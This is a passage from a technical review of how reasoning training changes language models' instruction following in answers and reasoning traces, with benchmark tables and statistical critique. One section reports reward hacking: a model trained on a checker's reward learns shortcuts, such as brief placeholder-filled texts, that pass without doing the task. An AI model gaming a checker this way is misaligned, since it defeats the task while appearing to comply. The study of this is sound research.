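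The copy trained on reasoning alone scored 35.7 on IFEval. Adding examples of instruction following raised this to 70.4, while the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, barely changed (74.6 and 74.5). The larger amount of training data probably doesn't explain the gain, since adding safety examples raised the IFEval score to only 40.9 and adding multilingual examples to only 39.6. Replacing the programming examples with a different programming dataset lowered the IFEval score to 26.6. Two reasoning models with nearly the same mathematics score could differ by more than 40 points in answer control because of their non-mathematics data. This is the most direct evidence that comparing released models can mislead.

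Comparing branches can also show whether a loss lasts. In one 7B experiment, DPO lowered the SFT checkpoint's IFEval score by two points. After reinforcement learning, the branch from the SFT checkpoint scored 82.8 and the branch from the DPO checkpoint scored 82.3. The earlier loss therefore made almost no difference by the end, though each figure comes from a single run.

In another pair of branches, Ettinger and colleagues trained an early version of the 7B Instruct model with and without the Think model's SFT stage first. The version with that stage scored 84.7 on IFEval and the other scored 81.0. The team reports that the Instruct models' answers contained no remnants of thinking traces. The higher score could come from having learned to write traces, even though the model no longer writes them, or from practice in following precise instructions, the skill IFEval tests. About 359,000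 of the Think SFT examples, or one in six, were exercises in that skill, with responses that a checker had confirmed complied. A third branch, with those examples removed from the Think SFT data, would show whether the traces themselves had helped.

Because of the same history, Instruct can't serve as the "no reasoning training" half of a comparison with Think. The RL-Zero models are more useful for that purpose. The institute trained them by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model, in separate branches with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following, general chat or a mixture. The mathematics and instruction-following branches therefore have the same starting weights but different rewards and prompts. A tester could score both the answer and the trace in each branch, and also in the base model if it writes out some working when prompted. The main risk is that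 the base model may rarely obey instructions to begin with, which would leave little room for training to make it worse.

Even these branches share whatever the base model learned earlier. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* addresses this by using synthetic problems and controlling the data at every stage, including pre-training. It studies problem solving, not obedience, but in its experiments reinforcement learning carried reasoning over to a new kind of surface context only if the model had seen at least a little of that context in pre-training. If instructions about the trace work the same way, the effect of reasoning training on trace control could depend on whether the model had seen any such instructions beforehand. Comparing models that differ only in the last stage of training would not reveal this.

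### One set of weights, with and without a trace

Comparing one model's answers with thinking on and off, as Senthil Kumar did, isolates the effect of writing a reasoning trace. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, writing a trace barely changed Qwen3-32B's score on IFEval (86.5 with thinking on, 87.5 with it off) but raised its score on IFBench (37.3 with thinking on, 31.3 with it off).

To show an effect of training, this comparison also needs a "before" model. Suppose answer control is 80% before reasoning training, 65% afterward with thinking on, and 78% afterward with it off. Most of the loss then depends on the model writing a trace. If the last figure were 65% as well, the loss would lie in what the weights had learned about writing answers. (Giving one model another model's trace can separate these further.)

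Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used this method on a different problem. They wanted to know at which stage models begin to give much the same response every time. They took 13 of the 7B Olmo 3 checkpoints: the base model, three each from Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. Each wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks. After removing the traces, the team turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, $e_i$, and computed

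$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where *K* is 16 and the cosine is 1 for two answers that point in the same direction. *D* is therefore 0 if all the answers mean the same and higher if they differ.

On average, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in Think and 38% in Instruct. DPO removed another 4% in Think and 23% in Instruct. Reinforcement learning then restored 4% in Think but removed 5% in Instruct. The final Think model kept 38% of the base model's diversity and the final Instruct model kept 34%, compared with 93% for RL-Zero. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early loss to its SFT data, which came from only two teacher models. They acknowledge that Instruct's SFT stage began from the already narrowed Think checkpoint, so the two training lines aren't independent.

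Think differs from Instruct in its format as well as its data, because it writes a trace before answering. To separate the two effects, the team began the Think models' output with an empty thinking block, an opening marker followed directly by a closing one, so that the models went straight to their answers. If the format had caused the narrowing, this should have restored diversity. For the final Think model on GSM8K, diversity was almost unchanged, at 0.051 with the trace and 0.052 without it. The team concludes that the narrowing is in the weights and that suppressing the trace does not recover diversity on any of the tasks.

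Their own figures support that conclusion well for mathematics and for most of the open-ended tasks, but not for summarization. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, but the summaries also became much worse, so some of the added diversity may come from bad summaries.

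Diversity is different from control, though. A model that always gives the same reply, in capitals when told to use capitals and in ordinary type when not, has no diversity and perfect control. Another model might write 16 very different replies and ignore the instruction in all of them. On IFEval, about 83% of the fall in diversity remained among responses that met their constraints, which means the trained model obeyed in fewer different ways, not less often.

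An incidental result bears most directly on control. When the trace was suppressed, IFEval accuracy fell by 8%, compared with 18% for GSM8K and 32% for the geometry problems. So the trace seems to help Think follow instructions about its answer, or at least not to interfere. Karouzos and colleagues caution that an empty block is unlike anything in these models' training, so a model may do worse simply because it is unfamiliar. A model without a trace may also move its working into the answer, where it would break a word limit or a ban on commas. Any report of such a result should therefore include answer length.

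The study also has lessons for a control test on Olmo 3. When a model gives nearly the same answer each time, its answers to a particular prompt will almost always or almost never meet a given rule, even without the instruction, and which of the two happens can change between checkpoints. Each checkpoint therefore needs its own baseline without the instruction. Testers will also learn more from new prompts than from extra samples on old ones.

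The test instructions should be new, because the team found 7–30% overlap between Olmo 3's later training data and six benchmarks, including IFEval. Every checkpoint should also be tested with the same software and settings, because published scores for one checkpoint can differ by more than the effect under study. For example, Ettinger and colleagues report an IFEval score of 88.2 for the final 7B Think model, while Karouzos and colleagues report about 79. Karouzos and colleagues had the model pick its most likely token at every step instead of sampling.

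### What outsiders can test on closed models

When a model is available only through a company's interface, outsiders can measure answer control with and without an instruction. If the interface lets them reduce or turn off reasoning, they can also compare answers across those settings, but only the company can confirm that the settings use the same weights.

Measuring trace control requires the full text of the trace, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not supply when Kwon and colleagues ran their tests. Access can change with each release, so a tester should check the developer's current documentation and record the date and model version. A summary of the trace is not enough, because summarizing can change the language, length and punctuation that the checkers test. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the reply doesn't help either, because that text is part of the answer.

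Comparing a model before and after reasoning training is harder still, because companies seldom release the checkpoint from before that training. An older product from the same company isn't an adequate substitute, for the same reasons the MathIF ranking is hard to interpret. But the developer could run the comparison itself and publish trace and answer scores for both checkpoints without releasing any traces.

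## What training experiments have found

A few experiments have measured how often models follow instructions before and after reasoning training. The effect varied with the training method and the starting model. Training models to imitate long reasoning traces sharply reduced instruction-following in the one base model that had often followed instructions beforehand. Rewarding correct mathematics had no consistent effect. Training a model to follow instructions while reasoning made it follow them less often in its answer, by up to 47 percentage points.

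### Mathematics training on four base models

Fu and colleagues trained four base models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the mathematics-oriented Qwen2.5-Math in the same two sizes. The problems came from DeepScaler, a collection of about 40,000. They trained four copies of each model. One had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and another had SFT followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The other two had only reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and one of them also earned a bonus of 0.1 for using thinking markers. For SFT, the team used reasoning traces written by QwQ-32B, keeping the 18,000 examples that had a correct answer and a trace of at most 8,192 tokens.

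On the MathIF benchmark, hard accuracy for the 7B base model was 15.95%. It was 7.86% after SFT, 7.62% after SFT and reinforcement learning, 10.48% after reinforcement learning alone, and 14.52% with the bonus. The differences are easier to judge as numbers of prompts out of 420:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42 | 67 | 39 | 41 |
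| SFT | 33 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 33 | 32 | 30 | 36 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 40 | 44 | 35 | 33 |
| The same with the marker bonus | 46 | 61 | 32 | 33 |

Adding reinforcement learning after SFT moved the 7B model by one prompt. Reinforcement learning alone moved the 1.5B model by two. To see which drops are larger than chance would produce, treat each pair of scores as independent samples, so that the standard error of the difference is

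$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{420} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{420}}$$

For the 7B model, the drop after SFT is 8.1 points with a standard error of 2.2, which is far outside sampling error, and the drop after SFT and reinforcement learning is slightly larger. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the score by about 2.4 standard errors. That would be fairly good evidence on its own, but it is one of 16 comparisons, and about one in 20 will exceed two standard errors by luck. None of the drops in the other three models exceeds 1.2 standard errors. (All the models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more sensitive, but the totals don't show how many prompts switched.)

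Fu and colleagues describe the result as a slight but consistent drop, and 15 of the 16 trained scores are below the base score. The consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four comparisons for each model share one base score. If a base model scored high by chance, all four of its trained versions would appear to have got worse. The 1.5B model also had a credible loss in soft accuracy, from 27.26% to 20.44% after SFT and reinforcement learning. That drop is more than two standard errors even with the largest variance such scores can have.

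All eight scores after SFT are between 30 and 36 prompts, regardless of the starting model. This looks like a floor, because a model that ignored every constraint would still meet some of them, such as a generous word limit or a ban on a word it had no reason to use. If the floor is around 33 prompts, three of the base models started only six to nine prompts above it, so their small drops are weak evidence either way. The 7B model started about 34 prompts above it, and SFT removed nearly all of that margin. Running the prompts without the constraints would test this explanation, but the paper does not report doing so.

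The 7B model's loss also doesn't match its gain in mathematics. SFT raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 13.59% to 23.10%, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised it to 32.82% with a loss of one more prompt. Compliance was already near the floor after SFT, so this doesn't show that the second stage was harmless. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT lowered the mathematics average as well, from 18.91% to 14.39%, so better reasoning can't explain that model's loss. A simpler explanation for the SFT result is that the 18,000 examples contained long solutions and no instructions to obey. The Olmo 3 experiments are consistent with this, since adding instruction-following examples to a reasoning mixture doubled the IFEval score.

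### Which text MathIF's checker scores

Fu and colleagues don't say whether the MathIF checkers check the reasoning trace as well as the answer. In the benchmark's code repository, *MathIF*, each checker takes a string described only as the response, so whether the trace is included depends on what the evaluation script passes to it.

Judging by the published scores, the checker probably reads only the answer when markers separate it from the trace. Qwen3-32B met 86.11% of its constraints on the grade-school problems. If the checker also read an ordinary English trace before the answer, at least five of the 15 constraint types would almost certainly fail: capitals only, lowercase only, no commas, quotation marks around the whole response, and repeating the request first. If the types appear about equally often, a model that writes such a trace could then not score much above 67%.

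If so, the checker would have scored only the answers of the SFT copies, which had learned to write markers from QwQ-32B's examples. It would have scored the base models' working and answers together, because they had no such training. A short answer offers fewer chances to break a rule, which should have favored the SFT copies. They still did worst, which makes the 7B loss more convincing, unless many of their traces hit the 16,384-token cap before an answer began.

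The effect of the marker bonus is harder to interpret. With the bonus, the 7B model's score rose from 44 to 61 prompts, which Fu and colleagues count as a minor improvement. But text between the markers isn't scored, so the score could rise because the model learned to put its working there, without any change in control. The difference is also only about 1.8 standard errors, and the bonus had no effect on the two Qwen2.5-Math models.

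### Better on average, but on fewer prompts

Wei and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RLVR on the 7,500 MATH training problems, rewarding only a correct final answer, and then tested instruction following on IFEval and IFBench. They sampled 32 responses per prompt and computed pass@1 (the average success rate of a single response) and best@32 (the share of prompts on which at least one of the 32 responses succeeded).

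| Base model | Benchmark | Change in pass@1 | Change in best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 points | −9.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Both changes can happen at once because the two measures respond differently to how success is spread over prompts. If the model succeeds on prompt *i* with probability $p_i$, then over *N* prompts the expected values are

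$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \text{best@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

If a model obeys each of ten prompts 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10%. Its best@32, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries, is $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or about 97%. If training then makes the model always obey two of the prompts and never obey the other eight, pass@1 doubles to 20% and best@32 falls to 20%.

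The actual shift was in this direction but much milder. Prompts with mixed results moved toward complete success or complete failure. Qwen3-8B-Base's drop on IFEval amounts to a net loss of about 53 of the 541 prompts.

After this training, the model is more likely, on average, to obey a user who asks once. The fall in best@32 matters less to that user than its size suggests, because a model that obeys once in 32 tries is hardly under control and may have complied by accident. The fall matters more to a developer who plans to train for obedience next, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that the model samples.

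The rise in pass@1 also calls for caution because base models may ramble on after an answer in ways that break format rules. Training that rewards a clearly stated final result could fix this without making the model more responsive to instructions. The tests did not include a baseline without instructions. Wei and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, with a single random seed. The 32 responses per prompt therefore measure how much one trained model varies from sample to sample, but not how much a second training run would differ. The four rows of the table come from only two runs.

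### The nearest thing to a test of both texts

In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B-Base with two versions of it trained for 720 steps, one on mathematics and one on instruction following. They ran all three models on MathIF and ReasonIF, sampling 16 responses to each of 290 prompts per benchmark. They recorded whether each response had the correct result, whether it followed the instructions, and whether it did both.

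| Model | MathIF: correct | MathIF: obeys | MathIF: both | ReasonIF: correct | ReasonIF: obeys | ReasonIF: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Trained on mathematics | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% | 52.2% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
| Trained on instructions | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% |

Mathematics training improved the results but barely changed instruction-following, which rose by 0.3 points on one benchmark and fell by 0.4 on the other. With 290 prompts, a real change of a couple of points could easily go unnoticed, but a loss about as large as the 7B model's after SFT would have been visible.

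The MathIF and ReasonIF results don't quite show that control over the answer and control over the trace both stayed the same, because the two benchmarks may have scored much the same part of the output. ReasonIF's instructions apply to the working, which the test separates from the final result with a pair of answer tags. In a base model trained only by reward, that working is probably ordinary visible text rather than a trace between thinking markers. MathIF's instructions apply to what Wei and colleagues call the "entire mathematical response", which would include the same kind of working. The benchmarks also use different questions and instructions, so their scores can't be compared with each other.

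The team emphasizes that gains in correctness or obedience carry over only partly into responses that are both correct and obedient. This is close to what we would expect if correctness and obedience were unrelated. In that case, the mathematics-trained model would achieve both on MathIF in 47.2% × 25.3% of responses, or 11.9%, and the measured figure is 11.8%. The prediction is also within half a point for the base model on both benchmarks and for both trained models on ReasonIF. Only the instruction-trained model on MathIF falls short, at 14.8% against a predicted 16.2%. Obeying an instruction and solving the problem mostly didn't interfere with each other in these responses, but each succeeded less than half the time in most cases, so few responses achieved both.

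### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two teams' results appear to conflict most clearly for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which both trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Wei and colleagues measured a clear rise of 7.9 points. Fu and colleagues found that the model obeyed on 33 prompts, down from 41, but that fall is within sampling error.

The remaining conflict is between the 7B general model, which went from 67 prompts to 44 after reinforcement learning alone, and the gains on IFEval. Four differences could account for it:

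- The prompts differ. IFEval attaches constraints to general requests, and MathIF attaches them to mathematics problems, on which a mathematics-trained model has just practiced answering in one fixed way. When Wei's team used MathIF, the gain disappeared.
- The starting scores differ. Qwen2.5-7B began at 16% on MathIF and Qwen3-8B-Base at 25%, although the latter figure covers a selected 290 of the 420 prompts. A higher start leaves more room to fall, so this makes the absence of a loss in Qwen3-8B-Base more notable.
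- The training data differ in source and size, with about 40,000 DeepScaler problems in one study and 7,500 from MATH in the other.
- The measures differ. One team drew responses at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that makes sampling fairly random, and counted full compliance. The other averaged many responses at the more cautious setting of 0.7, and its best@32 scores did fall.

The prompts are probably the most important of these, because changing the benchmark removed the gain in one team's experiments. But that doesn't explain why one model's MathIF score fell and another's didn't. Chance is a reasonable explanation, since each model was trained only once and the drop was 2.4 standard errors.

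Only Fu and colleagues tested SFT on long traces, so their strongest result has been neither contradicted nor replicated. That result concerns imitation, and the paper's evidence that reinforcement learning weakens control is weaker.

### Rewarding obedience, and the price in mathematics

Training can also reward obedience directly. In the second branch of their main experiment, Wei and colleagues rewarded a response only if it met every constraint in its prompt. Each prompt had up to five constraints, drawn from 29 types that do not appear in IFEval. In the joint test, this kind of training raised obedience by 18.1 points on MathIF and 15.3 on ReasonIF.

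In the main experiment, training made the model much worse at mathematics. The share of problems in a fixed set that it failed on every attempt rose from 20.3% to 64.1%, and afterward there were almost no problems it solved every time. On the harder AIME problems, its chance of finding a correct solution fell for every number of attempts from four to 32. The trained model mostly gave an answer straight away instead of starting with step-by-step working.

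Correctness changed little by comparison in the joint test, rising by 1.8 points on MathIF and falling by 2.9 on ReasonIF. The models came from separate training runs, and both benchmarks contain many easier problems. ReasonIF's standard prompt also tells the model to think step by step, which may have restored the step-by-step reasoning that instruction training suppressed. Whatever the reason, the measured loss of correctness depends heavily on how the models are tested.

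Much of the gain in obedience came from shortcuts, such as a brief text filled with the required placeholders. A judge model sorted responses to instruction-following prompts into substantive ones, shortcuts and failures. Shortcuts rose from 4.5% of responses before training to 40.1% at the end. The judge classed 73.5% of the final model's responses that passed the checker as shortcuts. Yoon and colleagues found the same problem when they trained on a checker's reward.

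Following instruction training with mathematics training did not solve the problem. Within 20 steps of mathematics training, the share of problems with no correct attempts fell from 65.6% to 50.8%, and the model came to solve nearly half the problems on every attempt. The share with both correct and incorrect attempts shrank from 33.6% to 1.6%. GRPO learns only from these mixed problems, so almost none remained for further training to use. This result covers only 20 steps of one run, and the team does not claim that the loss was permanent.

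When the order was reversed, instruction training erased much of the earlier gain in mathematics. The team tried to prevent this by penalizing the model for drifting from a reference copy, testing three penalty strengths. The two weaker penalties only delayed the loss. The strongest largely protected the mathematics score but produced the smallest gain in instruction following. The longer Olmo 3.1 run described earlier improved both skills by rewarding them in the same stage, which suggests that training for one goal at a time is part of the problem. That run used a larger model, a different recipe and far more data, so the comparison is loose.

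### Teaching the trace to obey

Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B directly for trace control by having it imitate edited versions of its own traces. They collected traces on prompts carrying one of ReasonIF's six types of instruction, then edited each trace to follow its instruction. They used simple rules for capitals, commas, JSON and the closing disclaimer, and had GPT-4o rewrite the text for language and word limits. After editing, 95% of the traces complied.

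Training GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples raised its ReasonIF score for following instructions in the reasoning trace from 11% to 27%. Compliance rose from zero to 35% for the capitals rule, 14% for the disclaimer, and 9% for JSON. A model doesn't do any of these by habit, so the gains show real control. Word-limit compliance fell. With another 715 examples, the overall score reached 44% and word-limit compliance reached 38%.

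Accuracy on the 300 problems fell from 77% to 73% with the smaller training set, a difference that could be due to chance. With the larger set it fell to 68%, a drop of about 2.5 standard errors. Kwon and colleagues attribute that larger drop to overfitting, because the training questions were unlike the test questions. Training another copy on the same questions with the original traces would help separate the effect of obedience from that of any fine-tuning on such data.

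Training and test used the same six types of instruction, so the result shows that a model can learn to follow those six in its trace, but not that its trace has become easier to steer in general. The team also doesn't report how well the fine-tuned model followed instructions about its answer.

### Whether a gain in one text carries over to the other

In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models that had already been trained to reason, and scored both their reasoning traces and their answers before and after. They wanted to stop models from copying private information into their traces, and expected that a model that follows instructions in its trace would also follow a privacy rule there.

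The training examples started from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to grade-school problems. GPT-OSS-120B rewrote the reasoning trace in each solution to follow an instruction about its format, style or type of reasoning, such as using a bullet-point plan or the voice of Albert Einstein, and left the answer unchanged. One set of 1,000 examples contained instructions about the trace only. Of two larger sets, one added instructions about the answer, and the other also added instructions about both the trace and the answer.

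For each model, Puerto and colleagues trained 18 versions with different data and settings, and used a held-out part of MathIF to choose among them. The versions that obeyed best in the trace all came from the trace-only set. This is how they compared with the untrained models on IFEval, whose instruction types did not appear in training, and on MathIF's mathematics problems:

| Model | Trace obeys (IFEval) | Answer obeys (IFEval) | Correct results (MathIF) |
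|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34% → 56% | 70% → 37% | 28% → 14% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% → 65% | 85% → 41% | 41% → 24% |
| Qwen3 8B | 39% → 76% | 87% → 47% | 41% → 17% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38% → 68% | 90% → 54% | 45% → 29% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 39% → 42% | 58% → 38% | 35% → 17% |
| Phi 4 14B | 42% → 47% | 92% → 49% | 41% → 24% |

On IFEval, control over the reasoning trace rose clearly in the four Qwen3 models and slightly, if at all, in the two Phi models, while control over the answer fell sharply in all six. On MathIF, every model's trace score rose, by 7 to 25 points, and its answer score fell, by 11 to 47 points.

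The starting scores for traces, between 34% and 42%, are higher than ReasonIF's because many IFEval rules, such as including a certain keyword or avoiding a word, are easy to satisfy by accident in a long text. The Qwen3 gains are too large to explain that way, unless the rewritten style happens to satisfy more rules.

The fall in the answer score may have more than one cause. In every trace-only example, only the trace followed the instruction in the prompt, so a model trained on these examples could learn that instructions apply to the trace. The paper's main text doesn't mention separate IFEval prompts for the trace and the answer, so the trained models may have received an instruction about "the response" and applied it to the trace instead of the answer. The lower score would then reflect a failure to identify which part the instruction covered more than a failure to follow it.

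The privacy tests give this explanation mixed support. On a benchmark whose prompt forbids revealing passwords in either text, the trace-trained Qwen3 8B kept secrets in its trace 71% of the time, up from 13%, and its answer score slipped only from 97% to 91%. The 14B model did at least as well. In the 4B model, however, the answer score collapsed from 95% to 41%, even though the rule named both texts. (A nearly empty trace would also reveal nothing.)

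A further experiment by Puerto and colleagues helps locate the damage. They had fine-tuned with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be attached to a model or removed without changing the original. They used the adapter whose traces followed instructions best until the marker that closes the trace, then switched to the adapter whose answers followed instructions best.

For Qwen3 8B, the trace still followed instructions 76% of the time on IFEval, and the answer score returned to 86%, almost its original level. The earlier loss therefore came from using weights trained on the trace to write the answer, not from the model reading a trace that followed instructions. For Phi 4 14B, switching adapters restored the answer score only to 66%, compared with 90% when the answer adapter wrote both the trace and the answer, so the altered trace seemed to interfere in that model.

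With adapter switching, Qwen3 8B still solved only 23% of the math problems, compared with 41% before training. It solved 41% when the answer adapter generated both the trace and the answer, so most of the loss must come from the trace. Puerto and colleagues regard this as part of an inherent trade-off between reasoning and following instructions, but their data can't establish that. The training traces were rewrites of another model's solutions to easy problems, and imitating 1,000 of them could harm a model's math even if the prompts contained no instructions. Neither this experiment nor the GPT-OSS-20B one included a control to test for that.

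*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) tries to reduce the loss of skill on other tasks by changing less of the trace. The method finds the first place where a trace breaks its instruction, corrects that passage and trains the model on the correction alone. The paper reports that models follow instructions better in their traces and largely keep their other skills. If that holds up, some of the skill loss in the earlier experiments came from training models to imitate whole rewritten traces.

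The reverse, whether training a model to follow instructions in its answers also improves how well it follows them in its reasoning trace, is largely untested. The instruction reward used by Wei and colleagues improved instruction-following in the trace on ReasonIF, but it scored the full response, which would have included any visible reasoning. The model versions that Puerto and colleagues selected for the most obedient answers come closer to a test. In Qwen3 8B, the answer score on IFEval went from 87% to 85% and the trace score from 39% to 38%. Because the answer score did not improve, this result can't show whether an improvement would carry over to the trace.

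## Separating a longer reasoning trace from a changed way of answering

A drop in answer control after reasoning training has two likely explanations. The model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning between the user's instruction and its answer, and so become less likely to follow the instruction. Or training may have changed how the model writes answers, so that it would fail to follow the instruction just as often after a short trace. The 7B Qwen model lost the most control when Fu and colleagues trained it on examples from QwQ-32B. It learned both long traces and a new style of answer from those examples, so its score fits either explanation.

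If the problem is a longer reasoning trace, a user can repeat the instruction or ask for less reasoning, but a changed way of answering would probably take further training to undo.

### Making the trace longer or shorter

Fu and colleagues sorted the responses of three models into six groups by trace length and found that longer traces went with lower compliance. This is weak evidence that length itself lowers compliance, because harder problems tend to have both longer traces and lower compliance.

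A second experiment avoids this by lengthening traces on the same problems. The team used a 1.5B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and made it continue by appending the word "Wait" each time it was about to end its trace. As the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight, soft accuracy on the grade-school problems fell steadily. The weights stayed the same, so a changed way of answering can't explain the fall. But the experiment covers only one small model and 90 problems, and the forced continuations make the trace unusual as well as longer. Making a model reconsider a simple problem eight times after solving it might worsen its answer for reasons unrelated to distance.

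The team also continued reinforcement learning on this model with four different limits on response length. The training program cut off any response that reached the limit and gave it no reward, which favored shorter reasoning.

| Limit during training | Prompts obeyed (of 420) | Soft accuracy | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72 (17.14%) | 36.62% | 36.13% |
| 1k tokens | 80 (19.05%) | 39.88% | 28.73% |
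| 2k tokens | 69 (16.43%) | 36.75% | 36.32% |
| 4k tokens | 71 (16.91%) | 35.87% | 40.03% |
| 8k tokens | 60 (14.29%) | 34.13% | 39.82% |

The gap in hard accuracy between the 1k and 8k runs is 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, so it is suggestive but not firm. The table only partly supports Fu and colleagues' description of a consistent decline that reflects a trade-off with reasoning. Raising the limit from 2k to 4k improved mathematics scores by 3.7 points without reducing obedience. Raising it from 4k to 8k did not improve mathematics scores, and the model obeyed the instructions on 11 fewer prompts.

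These runs can't separate the two explanations, because each limit produced different weights as well as different trace lengths. Some of the 1k run's advantage may also come from having more answers to score, since a model that had learned to finish within 1k tokens would rarely hit the test's 16,384-token cap before it answered.

### Repeating the instruction after the trace

If distance is the problem, moving the instruction closer to the answer should help. Fu and colleagues tested this by appending "Wait" and the original instruction to the end of the trace. This made the trace slightly longer but put the instruction right before the answer.

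For Qwen3-32B, hard accuracy rose from 43.81% (184 prompts) to 59.29% (249 prompts), a gain of about 4.5 standard errors. The evidence from the other two models is much weaker. The 1.5B model went from 72 prompts to 91, a gain of about 1.7 standard errors, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's soft accuracy rose only from 32.26% to 33.14%.

Qwen3-32B could therefore write a compliant answer on many prompts where it normally didn't. Its weights had kept the skill, but something about the text before the answer kept the model from using it. The cause may be the distance between the instruction and the answer, or repeating the instruction may have helped by giving it more emphasis. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt, before the trace begins, would test this. If that helped as much as repeating it after the trace, distance would not be the reason.

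Repeating the instruction also reduced correct results, from 70.00% to 63.81% for Qwen3-32B, from 31.67% to 22.38% for the 1.5B model, and from 51.90% to 30.00% for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. The team takes this as further evidence that obedience and reasoning compete. That looks doubtful for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which lost 22 points of correctness but gained almost no obedience. "Wait" alone may have led models to abandon correct results, and a run with "Wait" but no repeated instruction would show how often this happens.

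### Attention to the instruction

*When Thinking Fails* looks for the effect of a trace inside the model. When a model computes the next token, each layer gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information to take from it. These attention weights sum to 1. If $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$, averaged over the parallel attention units ("heads") in a layer, and $C$ is the set of tokens in the prompt that state the constraints, then "constraint attention" is

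$$\alpha = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} a_j$$

The researchers ran each prompt twice, once asking for a direct answer and once asking the model to think step by step first, and compared the model's attention to the constraints while it wrote the answer. This attention was usually lower after a reasoning trace. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the drop was larger on average where reasoning had made compliance worse, especially in the early and middle layers. Where reasoning had helped, attention to the constraints often rose as the answer began.

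The overall drop in attention to the instruction is weak evidence, because adding text lowers this measure automatically. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, each token would get 1%. After a 900-token trace, each would get 0.1%, although each instruction token would still get as much attention as any other token. The difference between the cases where reasoning hurt and those where it helped is better evidence, since both include a trace. However, that difference is only a correlation, and the detailed plots come from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

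The same paper also has evidence against length as the explanation. For 13 models on two benchmarks, the researchers correlated trace length with the change in compliance that reasoning brought. All 26 correlations were between −0.18 and 0.15, and most were close to zero. The two most negative, −0.18 and −0.16 on IFEval, came from the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but even −0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

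This conflicts with the forced-lengthening experiment less directly than it seems to. *When Thinking Fails* prompted models to think about "the constraints and conditions in the instruction", so a longer trace could discuss the instruction more, and closer to the answer. A long mathematical trace might never mention it. The distance between the last mention of the instruction and the answer may matter more than the length of the trace, and a tester can record both.

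### Changes at the first token

Evidence that training changes the response regardless of the trace comes from comparing next-token probabilities. Wei and colleagues took texts written by a base model, fed the same beginnings to the base model and its trained versions, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$:

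$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where $\text{KL}(P\|M) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{M(v)}$ over all candidate tokens $v$. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and about 0.69 when they have no token in common. These are the averages for the two models trained only on mathematics:

| Base model | Prompts | First token | Tokens 2–4 | Tokens 17–63 | Later, except the last 5% |
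|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME | 0.596 | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | 0.139 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | 0.140 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME | 0.134 | 0.057 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | 0.174 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | 0.095 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

In every row, the change was greatest at the first token, before the model had written anything, so a long trace can't have caused the change there. The IFEval and IFBench rows matter most because they show that training on mathematics changed how the models began responding to instructions that weren't part of that training.

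A small change at the first token can still alter the rest of a response, since one that begins with "Alright" is likely to continue differently from one that begins with "Answer". When Wei and colleagues forced their instruction-trained models to open with step-by-step working, the models solved more mathematics problems within 32 tries. Forcing the base models to open with a direct answer reduced the performance of Qwen3-8B-Base but not Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

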